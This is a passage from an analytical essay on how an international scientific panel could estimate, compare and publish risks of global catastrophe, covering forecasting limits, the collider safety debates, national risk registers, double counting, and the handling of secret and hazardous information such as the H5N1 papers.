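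Newer surveys haven't settled the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe involving AI by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, and contrasts this with an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts surveyed in May and June 2026 thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. The estimate for 2050 could therefore be 2% or over 50%, depending on how much harm the question specifies.

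### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Risk estimates that come from a calculation look much firmer than those that don't. Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and experts can't be certain of that.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. X can happen in two ways that exclude each other, either with A true or with A false. The chance that A is true and X happens is P(A) multiplied by P(X|A), the probability of X given A. The same reasoning applies when A is false. Adding the two gives the full probability:

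P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A report normally gives only P(X|A), the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability, which makes the total about a thousand times the published figure.

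The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Report's estimate | Chance of a serious flaw | Chance of catastrophe if flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

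The last row shows why this matters mainly for very small probabilities. If an estimate of one in a billion is wrong, the true risk could be much higher, but it could be lower by at most one in a billion.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

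Arguments can fail in their calculations, their model or the underlying theory. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory behind it did not include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within and had not yet been discovered.

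The weak point in the method is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. In the table, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million removes almost the whole effect. It is roughly the probability a reader would have assigned to the catastrophe without the report, and it is often little more than a hunch. Readers can use the formula to show that a published figure is too precise, but not to calculate the right one.

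Even so, a panel could use the formula to decide where to put its effort. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so a second line of evidence is more useful than a more precise estimate from the first. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second tries to show that the danger is real.

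### The collider safety reviews

Physicists faced these problems in 1999, when some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the Earth. The main worry was a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that might convert all the matter it touched into more of the same. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger. Both had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets impossible, but they also used evidence from nature. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions elsewhere in space for billions of years, including on the Moon, without destroying it.

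From such evidence, one group calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe over the collider's ten-year run was below 1 in 50 million. The other group's upper limit varied with its assumptions. In the first version of its paper, the most cautious assumptions gave a limit of about 1 in 10,000, and the group wrote that such cases still left "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that these limits were not reassuring. With 6 billion people alive at the time, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and no government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. After Kent's criticism, the second group recalculated its most cautious limit as 1 in 100,000, which still allowed 60,000 expected deaths, and withdrew its reassuring remarks. By then the US government had approved the collider, relying partly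 on the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

The first group had also written that its result made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. Its upper limit on the risk of destroying the Earth works out to 1 in 500 million per year, which allows a risk of up to 63% over that period.

These figures were upper limits, not estimates. The Moon's survival rules out a high risk but is consistent with either a small risk or none, and Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. He objected that the reviewers had presented the limits as sufficient on their own. A panel should label limits and estimates clearly and agree on what counts as an acceptable risk before seeing the result.

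In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe Earth's survival even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence on when planets formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The correction made the collider look safer, but it came too late to inform the decision.

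The debate resumed over the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, where the main fear was black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, mentioned a probability below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> at a conference. The chance of an unnoticed mistake in the reasoning behind that figure is vastly larger, so the figure is almost useless as a measure of the real risk.

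The written analysis was more persuasive because it relied on several layers of argument. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. If both ideas were wrong, the survival of very dense stars would still rule out the dangerous kinds.

Ord and colleagues praised this approach but did not think it settled the matter. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being seriously flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was. Most physicists would probably put it far lower, since a flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean that there is a way to destroy the planet, but that judgement also deserved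 a written defence.

### Can anyone check such probabilities?

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes. Human extinction could happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting contests are poorly suited to such risks, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. The lack of a link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs has since supported their argument.

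Researchers can test the methods used to estimate these probabilities, though not the final number. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model that predicts rare disasters also predicts the right number of smaller ones. For example, a model of pandemics that kill a billion people should also predict how often outbreaks kill 100,000, which researchers can compare with the historical record.

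Forecasters can also test their predictions of unlikely events by pooling them. If they gave 300 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance each and none happened, it would be hard to argue that the true chances were as high as 1 in 100, because there would then have been a 95% chance of at least one happening. Testing one-in-a-million forecasts in the same way, to rule out true chances of 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 forecasts.

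Probabilities can be checked against the record down to about 1 in 1,000, and only for events that resemble past ones. A record of natural outbreaks is weak evidence about a pathogen designed to spread. For rarer events or new hazards, the reliability of a probability depends entirely on the reasoning behind it, so the IPCC's rule about explaining judgements matters more here than its table of likelihood terms.

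In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. In each of its reports, a panel could publish the full range of estimates, the main reasons for the high and low ends, and the events that would narrow the range. Telling governments "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5 by 2100, with low agreement" is uncomfortable, but it is more honest than giving a median and more useful than saying "exceptionally unlikely".

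## Comparing unlike hazards in one report

Even with a reliable probability for every hazard, a government couldn't tell which is worst, because a 1% chance of a pandemic and a 1% chance of a supervolcanic eruption could mean very different numbers of deaths. To compare them, a panel would have to measure both by the same outcome, over the same period, and treat uncertainty in the same way. Governments and expert groups have made these choices differently and ended up with very different priorities.

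### Choosing a measure

Suppose influenza has an 80% chance of killing 10 million people by 2100, and an engineered pathogen has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. Each hazard then has 8 million expected deaths. Other measures rank one hazard higher, but not always the same one.

| Measure | Influenza | Engineered pathogen | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths by 2100 | 8 million | 8 million | Tie |
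| Most likely death toll | 10 million | None | Influenza |
| Chance of extinction | None | 0.1% | Pathogen |
| Recovery time if it happens | A few years | No recovery | Pathogen |

No calculation can show which measure is right. People who think extinction is far worse than 8 billion deaths, because it would also prevent all future generations, will rank the pathogen first, while a health minister planning hospital capacity has good reason to rank influenza first.

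Recovery time would help to distinguish disasters with similar death tolls, but it is very hard to estimate. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study for the US government, assigns medium confidence to existing knowledge of how societies recover from catastrophes. It assigns low confidence to existing knowledge of whether a catastrophe would lead to the collapse of civilisation, or whether survivors could rebuild.

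The length of the period matters too. A longer period raises every probability, and it can also include dangers that don't exist yet. If nobody could build the engineered pathogen before 2040, a ten-year assessment would put its risk at zero.

The panel would also need a rule for uncertain probabilities. Suppose experts think the chance of the pathogen killing everyone could be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and consider each equally likely. The middle figure gives 8 million expected deaths, the same as for influenza. The average of the three is 0.37%, which gives about 30 million. A very cautious panel might use the highest figure and get 80 million, and a sceptical one might use the lowest and get 0.8 million.

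The average is the correct figure for calculating expected deaths. It is well above the median because the highest estimate accounts for most of it, so a panel that published only medians would understate this kind of risk.

### The British risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 95 risks, from floods to terrorist attacks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and place it on a grid.

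The likelihood score covers the next five years, or two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats change faster. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Canada also scores scenarios for likelihood and impact, as described in Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*.

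This approach suits emergency planning because a definite scenario gives hospitals, power companies and local councils something to prepare for. It would be wasteful for each of them to plan for the end of civilisation. But a panel on global catastrophic risks would be most interested in the extremes that officials exclude.

The pandemic scenario shows how much they leave out. The 2026 guide assumes that up to half the population falls ill, and an earlier online edition from the Cabinet Office assumes that 2.5% of cases are fatal. Together, these figures imply about 860,000 deaths in the UK, or 1.25% of the population. The same rate worldwide would mean about 100 million deaths. A disease that spread as widely would have to be eight times as deadly to kill a tenth of humanity.

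The scales also hide differences between extreme cases. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would score the same on this measure as one that killed everyone in Britain. All probabilities below 0.2% get the lowest likelihood score.

Officials also focus on harm within the UK even when an event happens abroad, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. This may be why the 2026 grid gives an impact score of 4 to a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve the UK or its allies, and 5 to the loss of drinking water. The 2025 grid gave the loss of drinking water a 1, so a review can move a risk from one end of the scale to the other.

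Sam Hilton told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that reasonable worst cases and capped scales make high-impact risks look less serious. The evidence drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and a study of Britain's preparations for Covid-19. In a 2023 House of Lords debate, a member recalled being told that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. The government had prepared mainly for influenza.

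It has since started using several scenarios for some risks, which should make this kind of mistake less likely. But it assesses long-term problems such as climate change and AI in a separate exercise with different methods, so readers can't use the register to compare them with a pandemic.

### The RAND assessment

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress asked for a broader assessment, covering the risk from six hazards over the next 30 years. Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on each hazard and asked the same questions about its causes, its consequences, the quality of the evidence and possible ways to reduce the risk.

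They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities such as good health. They included the last three because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still stop a society from functioning. Their scale for deaths has four bands, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". It goes much higher than the British scale, but its top band still groups the loss of a billion people with extinction.

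Willis and colleagues decided against using probabilities as their main way of comparing hazards. Evidence was sparse for several hazards, and they doubted that even a structured survey of experts would produce reliable figures for new or poorly understood risks. They also thought that reducing such different processes to one number would hide more information than it revealed. They still reported probability estimates where they found them.

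| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; global effects uncertain | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | One object 3 km across about every 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations | Constant or falling |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
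| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on engineered ones | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Very little | Rising, by an unknown amount |

They concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing. This judgement is reasonable, since the hazards that are not getting worse are also the rarest, but it does not come from a calculation.

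They then sorted examples of each hazard by the quality of the evidence and how far the damage would spread. Governments can plan for a small asteroid or a stronger hurricane with their existing emergency systems, because the effects are regional and fairly well understood. Hazards with global or poorly understood effects, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, require more research and new institutions.

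The figures allow a direct comparison of the two natural hazards. Over 30 years, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2%, and the chance of a 3 km asteroid hitting Earth is about 3 in a million. The eruption is almost 700 times as likely, though the asteroid might kill more people. For the other four hazards, the study describes well what researchers know but gives Congress no way to tell which is worst.

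### Two expert exercises from 2026

Thirty researchers published a horizon scan, a structured search for emerging problems, in *One Earth* in November 2026. Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge led the work. Cremades (2026), one of the researchers, explains that they looked for emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophes that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems such as food, energy and government.

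The ranking covers 15 issues and is based on the experts' scores. The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems came first, followed by states that lack the capacity to govern well and cascading failures of the global food system. Climate-driven displacement and the uncertain future of the ocean's ability to absorb carbon completed the top five. Lower-ranked issues included collisions between objects in orbit, autonomous weapons and a sudden end to solar geoengineering. Five issues centre on AI and six on climate change.

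The list is useful for deciding what to study next, but it isn't a ranking of the greatest dangers. Nuclear war and pandemics have no entries of their own, presumably because they are neither new nor neglected. The experts did the scan in 2024, and Cremades notes that several of the issues have since become news.

The Lancet commission on threats to health, which published its findings the month before, measured most of its 17 threats in the same unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes how the commissioners modelled a plausible best case and a plausible worst case for each threat from 2025 to 2100. The difference between the two is the loss that better policy could prevent.

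Fifteen threats each had a difference of more than a billion DALYs. Dockrill reports that a billion DALYs is about the burden of two Covid-19 pandemics. Obesity had the largest difference, at 23.1 billion, ahead of low educational attainment and income inequality. The commissioners put malicious AI and nuclear war, the two threats they identified as possible causes of extinction, in a separate tier.

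That separate tier was necessary because expected DALYs give little weight to a small chance of human extinction. If 8 billion people died and each lost 40 years of healthy life, the total would be 320 billion DALYs. A 0.1% chance of this comes to 320 million expected DALYs, less than a third of the commission's threshold and 1.4% of the figure for obesity. The calculation also excludes the people who would never be born.

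The same arithmetic supports the commission's decision to leave out supervolcanoes. At the rate Willis and colleagues give, the chance of a supereruption in 75 years is about 0.5%. The eruption would have to kill more than 60% of humanity for the expected loss to reach a billion DALYs, and even then much of that loss might not be preventable.

### Interactions and double counting

Comparisons usually treat each hazard separately, but one disaster can make another more likely or harder to manage. Willis and colleagues suggest that a very severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and that a world damaged by nuclear war might struggle to deflect an asteroid. AI could help someone create a dangerous pathogen, and it could also help researchers develop a vaccine against it.

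Hazards can also share a cause. Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening this century. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. Now suppose that neither can happen unless international cooperation breaks down, which has a 20% chance, and that after a breakdown each has an independent 50% chance. Each disaster still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of both rises to 5% and the chance of at least one falls from 19% to 15%. Separate chapters would give the same 10% figures in either case, so readers could not tell the chance of both happening.

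Weak government is probably a common cause of this kind. Willis and colleagues and the *One Earth* researchers both say it worsens many risks at once. The Hazards Forum argued in evidence to a House of Lords committee that most existing plans assume risks are more separable than they now are.

Overlap between risks also makes them hard to add together. The Lancet commissioners warn against adding up their 15 figures, because the same ill health can count under several threats. The horizon scan has one entry for society's declining ability to work out what is true and another for the "collapse of the truth in the age of AI", and the two seem to describe much the same problem.

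Famine after a nuclear war is an especially important example. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a war that would kill 300 million people directly and 2 billion through famine, and a 0.5% chance of a famine from other causes that would also kill 2 billion.

| Trigger | Expected direct deaths | Expected famine deaths | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 3 million | 20 million | 23 million |
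| Other causes of famine | – | 10 million | 10 million |
| Total | 3 million | 30 million | 33 million |

A team writing about war would report 23 million expected deaths, and a team writing about food would report 30 million. Both figures would include the 20 million deaths expected from famines caused by war, so adding them to get 53 million would count those deaths twice.

A panel could avoid this by publishing a table like the one above for all its hazards. The row totals would show how many deaths governments could avoid by preventing each trigger, and the column totals would show how many they could avoid by protecting the food supply or other systems people need to survive. Both totals are useful, but adding a row total to a column total could count some deaths twice.

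### One ranking or separate profiles?

Willis and colleagues are right that a single ranking hides a lot. Readers of a numbered list can't tell whether the evidence for third place is much weaker than the evidence for fourth, or whether the order would change if the list measured extinction instead of expected deaths. A profile of each hazard can explain these points and show where in the chain of events a government could intervene. The Global Challenges Foundation's reports already take this form, though Orback (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, stresses that governments can't deal with the risks in isolation.

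Governments still have to set priorities, because money spent on pandemic vaccines can't be spent on grain reserves. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* describes an earlier British assessment that sorted national security risks into three tiers, giving the most weight to those that were both likely and severe. If a panel refused to compare hazards, officials would still rank them, perhaps by recent headlines or the results of a perception survey.

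But a finance ministry pays for specific measures, so it needs to know how much each measure would reduce a hazard as well as how large the hazard is. Suppose a billion dollars would reduce one hazard's 30 million expected deaths by 0.1%, saving 30,000 lives. The same money would be better spent on a hazard with 1 million expected deaths if it reduced them by 10%, because that would save 100,000 lives.

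Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so spending heavily on prevention would make little sense even if supervolcanoes ranked high. They also point out that being able to deflect an asteroid helps little against other hazards, whereas stronger civil defence would help in many disasters. A ranking of hazards might not reflect the value of such general measures, because each hazard alone might not justify their full cost.

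A panel should therefore publish a separate profile of each hazard, and every profile should report the same few measures over the same period, including expected deaths, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity and the chance of extinction. Governments could then sort the hazards by whichever measure they considered most important. If a hazard ranked near the top on every measure, there would be a strong case for looking for ways to reduce it.

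## Secret and dangerous information

Some of the evidence a panel would need is secret, and some is public but could help someone cause a disaster. Governments classify their war plans, target lists, procedures for ordering a nuclear launch and some of what they learn from biodefence research, so the panel would have to assess the risks without seeing all the evidence. It could read the dangerous public findings but would have to decide how much of them to repeat.

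The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this second problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data can be hazardous, and so can a general idea alone. Bostrom also pointed out that drawing attention to public facts can be dangerous, because someone who wants to do harm may not know which of thousands of published findings matter.

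The main danger is that a scientific panel would draw attention to hazardous information. The panel would rarely reveal new data, but it would search the literature, pick out the most important findings and explain them clearly, which would save an attacker a lot of work.

### What open sources show about nuclear war

Researchers have studied the effects of nuclear war for decades without seeing any war plans. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, published in the 1980s by the international scientific committee SCOPE, noted that countries officially kept their weapons inventories secret but that authoritative public estimates existed. The United States has since published the size of its stockpile for every year back to 1945.

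In *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), the American environmental group NRDC simulated its own country's war plan, modelling attacks on Russian missile silos, submarine bases and cities. The US government classifies the accuracy of its missiles, so the researchers used the figures common in unclassified studies.

The most thorough recent review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered. In the first of its two phases, only committee members with security clearances examined the classified modelling of how much smoke and other material nuclear explosions would release. They were instructed to publish a summary that gave results for a range of values and did not mention specific war scenarios. In the second phase, the whole committee worked from unclassified material.

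For that phase, the National Academies committee built four scenarios from public estimates of stockpiles. It generally assumed that each country would use about half its weapons, because some would be in reserve, under repair or destroyed before launch. It rounded the warheads' explosive power to four standard sizes, which don't necessarily match any real weapon.

| Scenario | Warheads used | In or near urban areas | Elsewhere |
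|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Russia | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |
| United States and China | 400 | 180 | 220 |
| India and Pakistan | 150 | 20 | 130 |
| A single warhead, to show resolve | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of targets matters a great deal because cities contain a lot of material that burns. The committee assumed that most weapons would hit military sites outside cities. If India and Pakistan instead aimed all 150 warheads at cities, there would be 7.5 times as many urban explosions. Only a few officials in each country know which assumption is closer to the truth.

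But a panel doesn't need to know the real targets to be useful. It could publish the expected harvest losses for several amounts of smoke, and officials who know their own country's plans could look up the closest case without revealing them. The committee recommended this kind of modelling and warned that the number of warheads could be more than double or less than half what it had assumed.

Most of the other gaps the National Academies identified have little to do with secrecy. Researchers don't know how much burnable material modern cities contain, how fire spreads through rubble, how high the smoke would rise or how quickly rain would wash it out. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the question. More measurements of urban fires would probably help resolve this disagreement more than access to war plans would.

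Classified models may not be more complete than public ones. Grego (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New UN Study*, quotes an earlier National Academies finding that the US Defense Department's models concentrate on immediate effects and military objectives. Military planners could therefore learn something new from an open study of famine or the collapse of trade.

The 2025 study included no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any of its four scenarios would affect the climate, harvests or people. The committee's instructions also excluded radioactive fallout. Critics in other countries could question the study because the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons paid for it, as the National Academies disclose.

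### Why secrecy isn't the main obstacle to a probability

The committee gave no probability for any of its scenarios. The Office of Technology Assessment had taken a similar approach in *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), written for the US Congress. It described several kinds of attack but deliberately ignored the events that might lead to them, "because their prediction is impossible".

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), written by a separate committee, lists seven broad ways a nuclear war could start, including escalation from a conventional war, an accident, an unauthorised launch and a decision based on false information. For each, an analyst would need to judge what leaders want, what they know and how they would react to each other. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, a 2019 article, finds that existing estimates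 of the risk rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty.

Classified records would help a little, since they might reveal false alarms that the public has never heard about. If they doubled the number of known serious incidents, an estimate of the yearly risk of war based on that number would also double, for example from 0.125–1.25% to 0.25–2.5%. But the top of the range would still be ten times the bottom, because nobody knows how close each incident came to war. The extra incidents would also be some evidence that false alarms are less dangerous than they seem, since none of them led to war.

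The US government seems not to have a better, secret estimate of the overall risk of nuclear war. The second part of the same project, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), reports many government studies of narrow questions but few of the overall risk. US intelligence agencies study the threats posed by adversaries, but they don't analyse how those adversaries might react to US plans. An international panel would need to understand such reactions on all sides, so it would need secrets from several rival governments.

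Officials decided that the full text of that report contained information unsuitable for general release. The National Academies published an abbreviated version in 2023 and a longer one, with some of the missing text restored, in 2024. Readers can't tell how much the text still withheld would change the conclusions.

### How the UN's nuclear panel gets its evidence

The UN's panel on the effects of nuclear war relies on published research, studies it commissions and information that people volunteer. The General Assembly called for data and expertise from UN bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Food Programme and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization.

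The Assembly "encourages" member states to supply relevant information but does not require them to, and the panel's terms of reference contain no procedure for handling classified material. At least one nuclear-armed state, the UK, seems unlikely to volunteer much. It voted against the panel and argued in its explanatory statement, *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, that the panel could not produce "new" evidence.

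The panel has instead tried to consult widely. Its working groups began by collecting studies and discussing possible scenarios. Cetto, the chair, told governments that the first meetings with outside experts would follow in December 2025. The Assembly provided for UN meeting facilities and webcasts for up to ten days of such consultations a year in 2025 and 2026. According to Human Rights Now, civil society groups at the April 2026 consultation asked for regular contact with the panel and stressed the importance of open scientific dialogue.

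In a speech, *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* (Nakamitsu, 2026), the UN's disarmament chief said that the findings must reach the public as well as governments, for democratic accountability. Publishing the findings suits a study limited to the effects of a war, because the panel can assume the war happens, as the National Academies did, and let anyone check the result. It would work much less well if governments asked the panel how likely the war was.

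### The bird flu papers

Deciding what to publish is harder in biology. In 2011, two research teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in the United States and Japan. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of those with confirmed infections had died. The true death rate was probably lower, since doctors tend to miss mild cases.

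The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. Its members feared that a hostile government or group could use the papers to start a pandemic. A well-meaning laboratory could also repeat the experiment and let the virus escape.

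Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other scientists needed them to check the results. Fairness was also at issue, because countries where the virus was spreading had shared samples with foreign laboratories and could reasonably object if those laboratories kept the findings from them.

As a compromise, the board proposed giving the full papers only to people with a legitimate need for them. But nobody had a system for deciding who those people were or for stopping them from passing the papers on. Experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 concluded that publishing everything after a delay would be better than publishing part of it immediately. In March the US board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12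 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June.

The review came too late to keep the work secret. Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in September 2011, and many people had seen the manuscripts. The 12–6 vote also shows that experts can disagree about whether the same paper is safe to publish.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to *Science*. An international panel's chapter on pandemics would have authors in many countries, and some might need a licence just to send the others a draft.

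### The warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists chose to publish a warning about mirror life, the hypothetical organisms that the Lancet commission later left off its list. Some of them had earlier hoped to create mirror cells. In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, Adamala and colleagues (2024) wrote that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators would be able to control them. They released a technical report of about 300 pages with the article.

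They thought making such an organism was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They wanted researchers, funders, governments and the public to discuss the danger while there was still time to prevent it.

The argument against publishing is that it told everyone, including people who would want such a weapon, that this line of research could be catastrophic, and that this can't be undone. The technical report's length adds to the concern, because a short warning would have been enough to alert funders.

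A short warning without evidence would have been easy to dismiss. The scientists were asking colleagues to give up promising research, and those colleagues would want to check the reasoning. Secrecy would also have left open the most likely route to disaster, which was a well-meaning laboratory building the organism without realising the danger. Publishing was probably the right choice, mainly because nobody could yet use the information to cause harm.

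The bird flu papers were a harder case because they described work that two laboratories had already done. A panel could apply the same distinction. It should usually describe a danger openly if people need to know about it to prevent it, but leave out instructions that would help someone who already had the necessary skills and equipment.

### Five ways to handle restricted evidence

The simplest arrangement is to use only open literature, as the UN's nuclear panel largely does. Every reader can then check the sources, and no government can claim that secret evidence supports the panel's conclusions. But governments can still influence the result by releasing only the findings that suit them. Information hazards also remain, because a review of public papers can be a useful guide for an attacker.

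A panel could instead let a small group with security clearances read the secret material, as the National Academies did. This is much harder internationally, because each country grants its own clearances. An American clearance doesn't give access to Chinese files, and neither government is likely to clear the other's scientists. The UN's nuclear panel has members from both countries' weapons laboratories, but if they know relevant secrets, they can't legally share them with each other.

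Confidential annexes would give governments information withheld from the public. The Office of Technology Assessment did something similar in 1979, when it made classified versions of two of its four working papers available to qualified readers. That worked within one government, but an annex shared with every member of a UN panel would reach rival states, and one on engineered pathogens could reach a state that wanted to make them.

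A panel could also publish a range of probabilities without explaining how it reached them. For example, it might say only that an engineered pandemic has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 50 chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Most officials can decide how much to spend on vaccines without the technical details, but other experts need them to judge whether the range is sound. Having two teams estimate the range separately would help, though both could make the same mistaken assumption.

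Finally, a panel could ask outside reviewers to look for dangerous passages before publication. This is the best option for biology, provided the review happens before the draft circulates widely. Bressler and Alstott's panel would publish its reviewers' comments, but a comment explaining why a paragraph was dangerous could do as much harm as the paragraph itself. The National Academies keep such comments confidential, and a panel could do the same for this one type of review.

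The reviewers would need narrow powers, because governments could use broad ones to remove embarrassing findings. They should be able to delete details that would help someone carry out an attack, but not conclusions about how large a risk is or how badly a country has prepared for it. The panel should also state in the published text where it has removed something and give the general reason.

### Can 193 governments keep a secret?

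The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people have access. If each person who reads a secret annex has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak over five years is about 10% with 20 readers and 62% with one delegate from each of 193 countries. Most delegates would also show the annex to colleagues, which would raise the risk further.

In 2021, journalists obtained drafts of two IPCC reports months before publication. The leaks did little harm because the IPCC eventually publishes its drafts, but they show that a document sent to every government and hundreds of reviewers is unlikely to stay private.

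The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is a better example of an international body that holds secrets. It has 193 member states and keeps confidential information about their chemical plants and former weapons sites. A treaty requires governments to provide this information, and a professional staff controls who can see the most sensitive parts. A scientific panel created by a General Assembly resolution could not compel anyone to hand over secrets, and its unpaid authors would work from universities around the world. Even the chemical weapons body is a target for hackers. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers, accusing them of trying to hack into the organisation's network.

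A panel that could keep secrets would still have trouble convincing people of conclusions based on them. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and published a shorter version. A Senate committee later found that the public version had left out many caveats and dissenting opinions, which made the agencies seem more certain than they were. The main conclusions were wrong, and readers of the public version could not check them.

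An international panel would face even more suspicion, because any secret evidence would come from governments with an interest in the result. For instance, a state that wanted more money for biodefence might share only its most alarming findings. Scientists from other countries could not test those findings, and governments that disliked the panel's conclusion would have a good reason to reject it.

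A panel should not base any conclusion on evidence that only some of its members can see. This rule would do little harm to its work on asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, where most of the evidence is public. For nuclear war, the panel could publish results for a range of assumptions and let governments compare them with their own plans. For engineered pandemics, it would have to publish a vaguer report and accept some disagreement about what to leave out.

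## How governments approve reports and what that does to them

Governments must agree on every line of an IPCC summary for policymakers. This gives the findings unusual political weight, but it lets any government hold up a sentence it dislikes. A panel on global catastrophic risks would need governments to approve more alarming findings in the same way.

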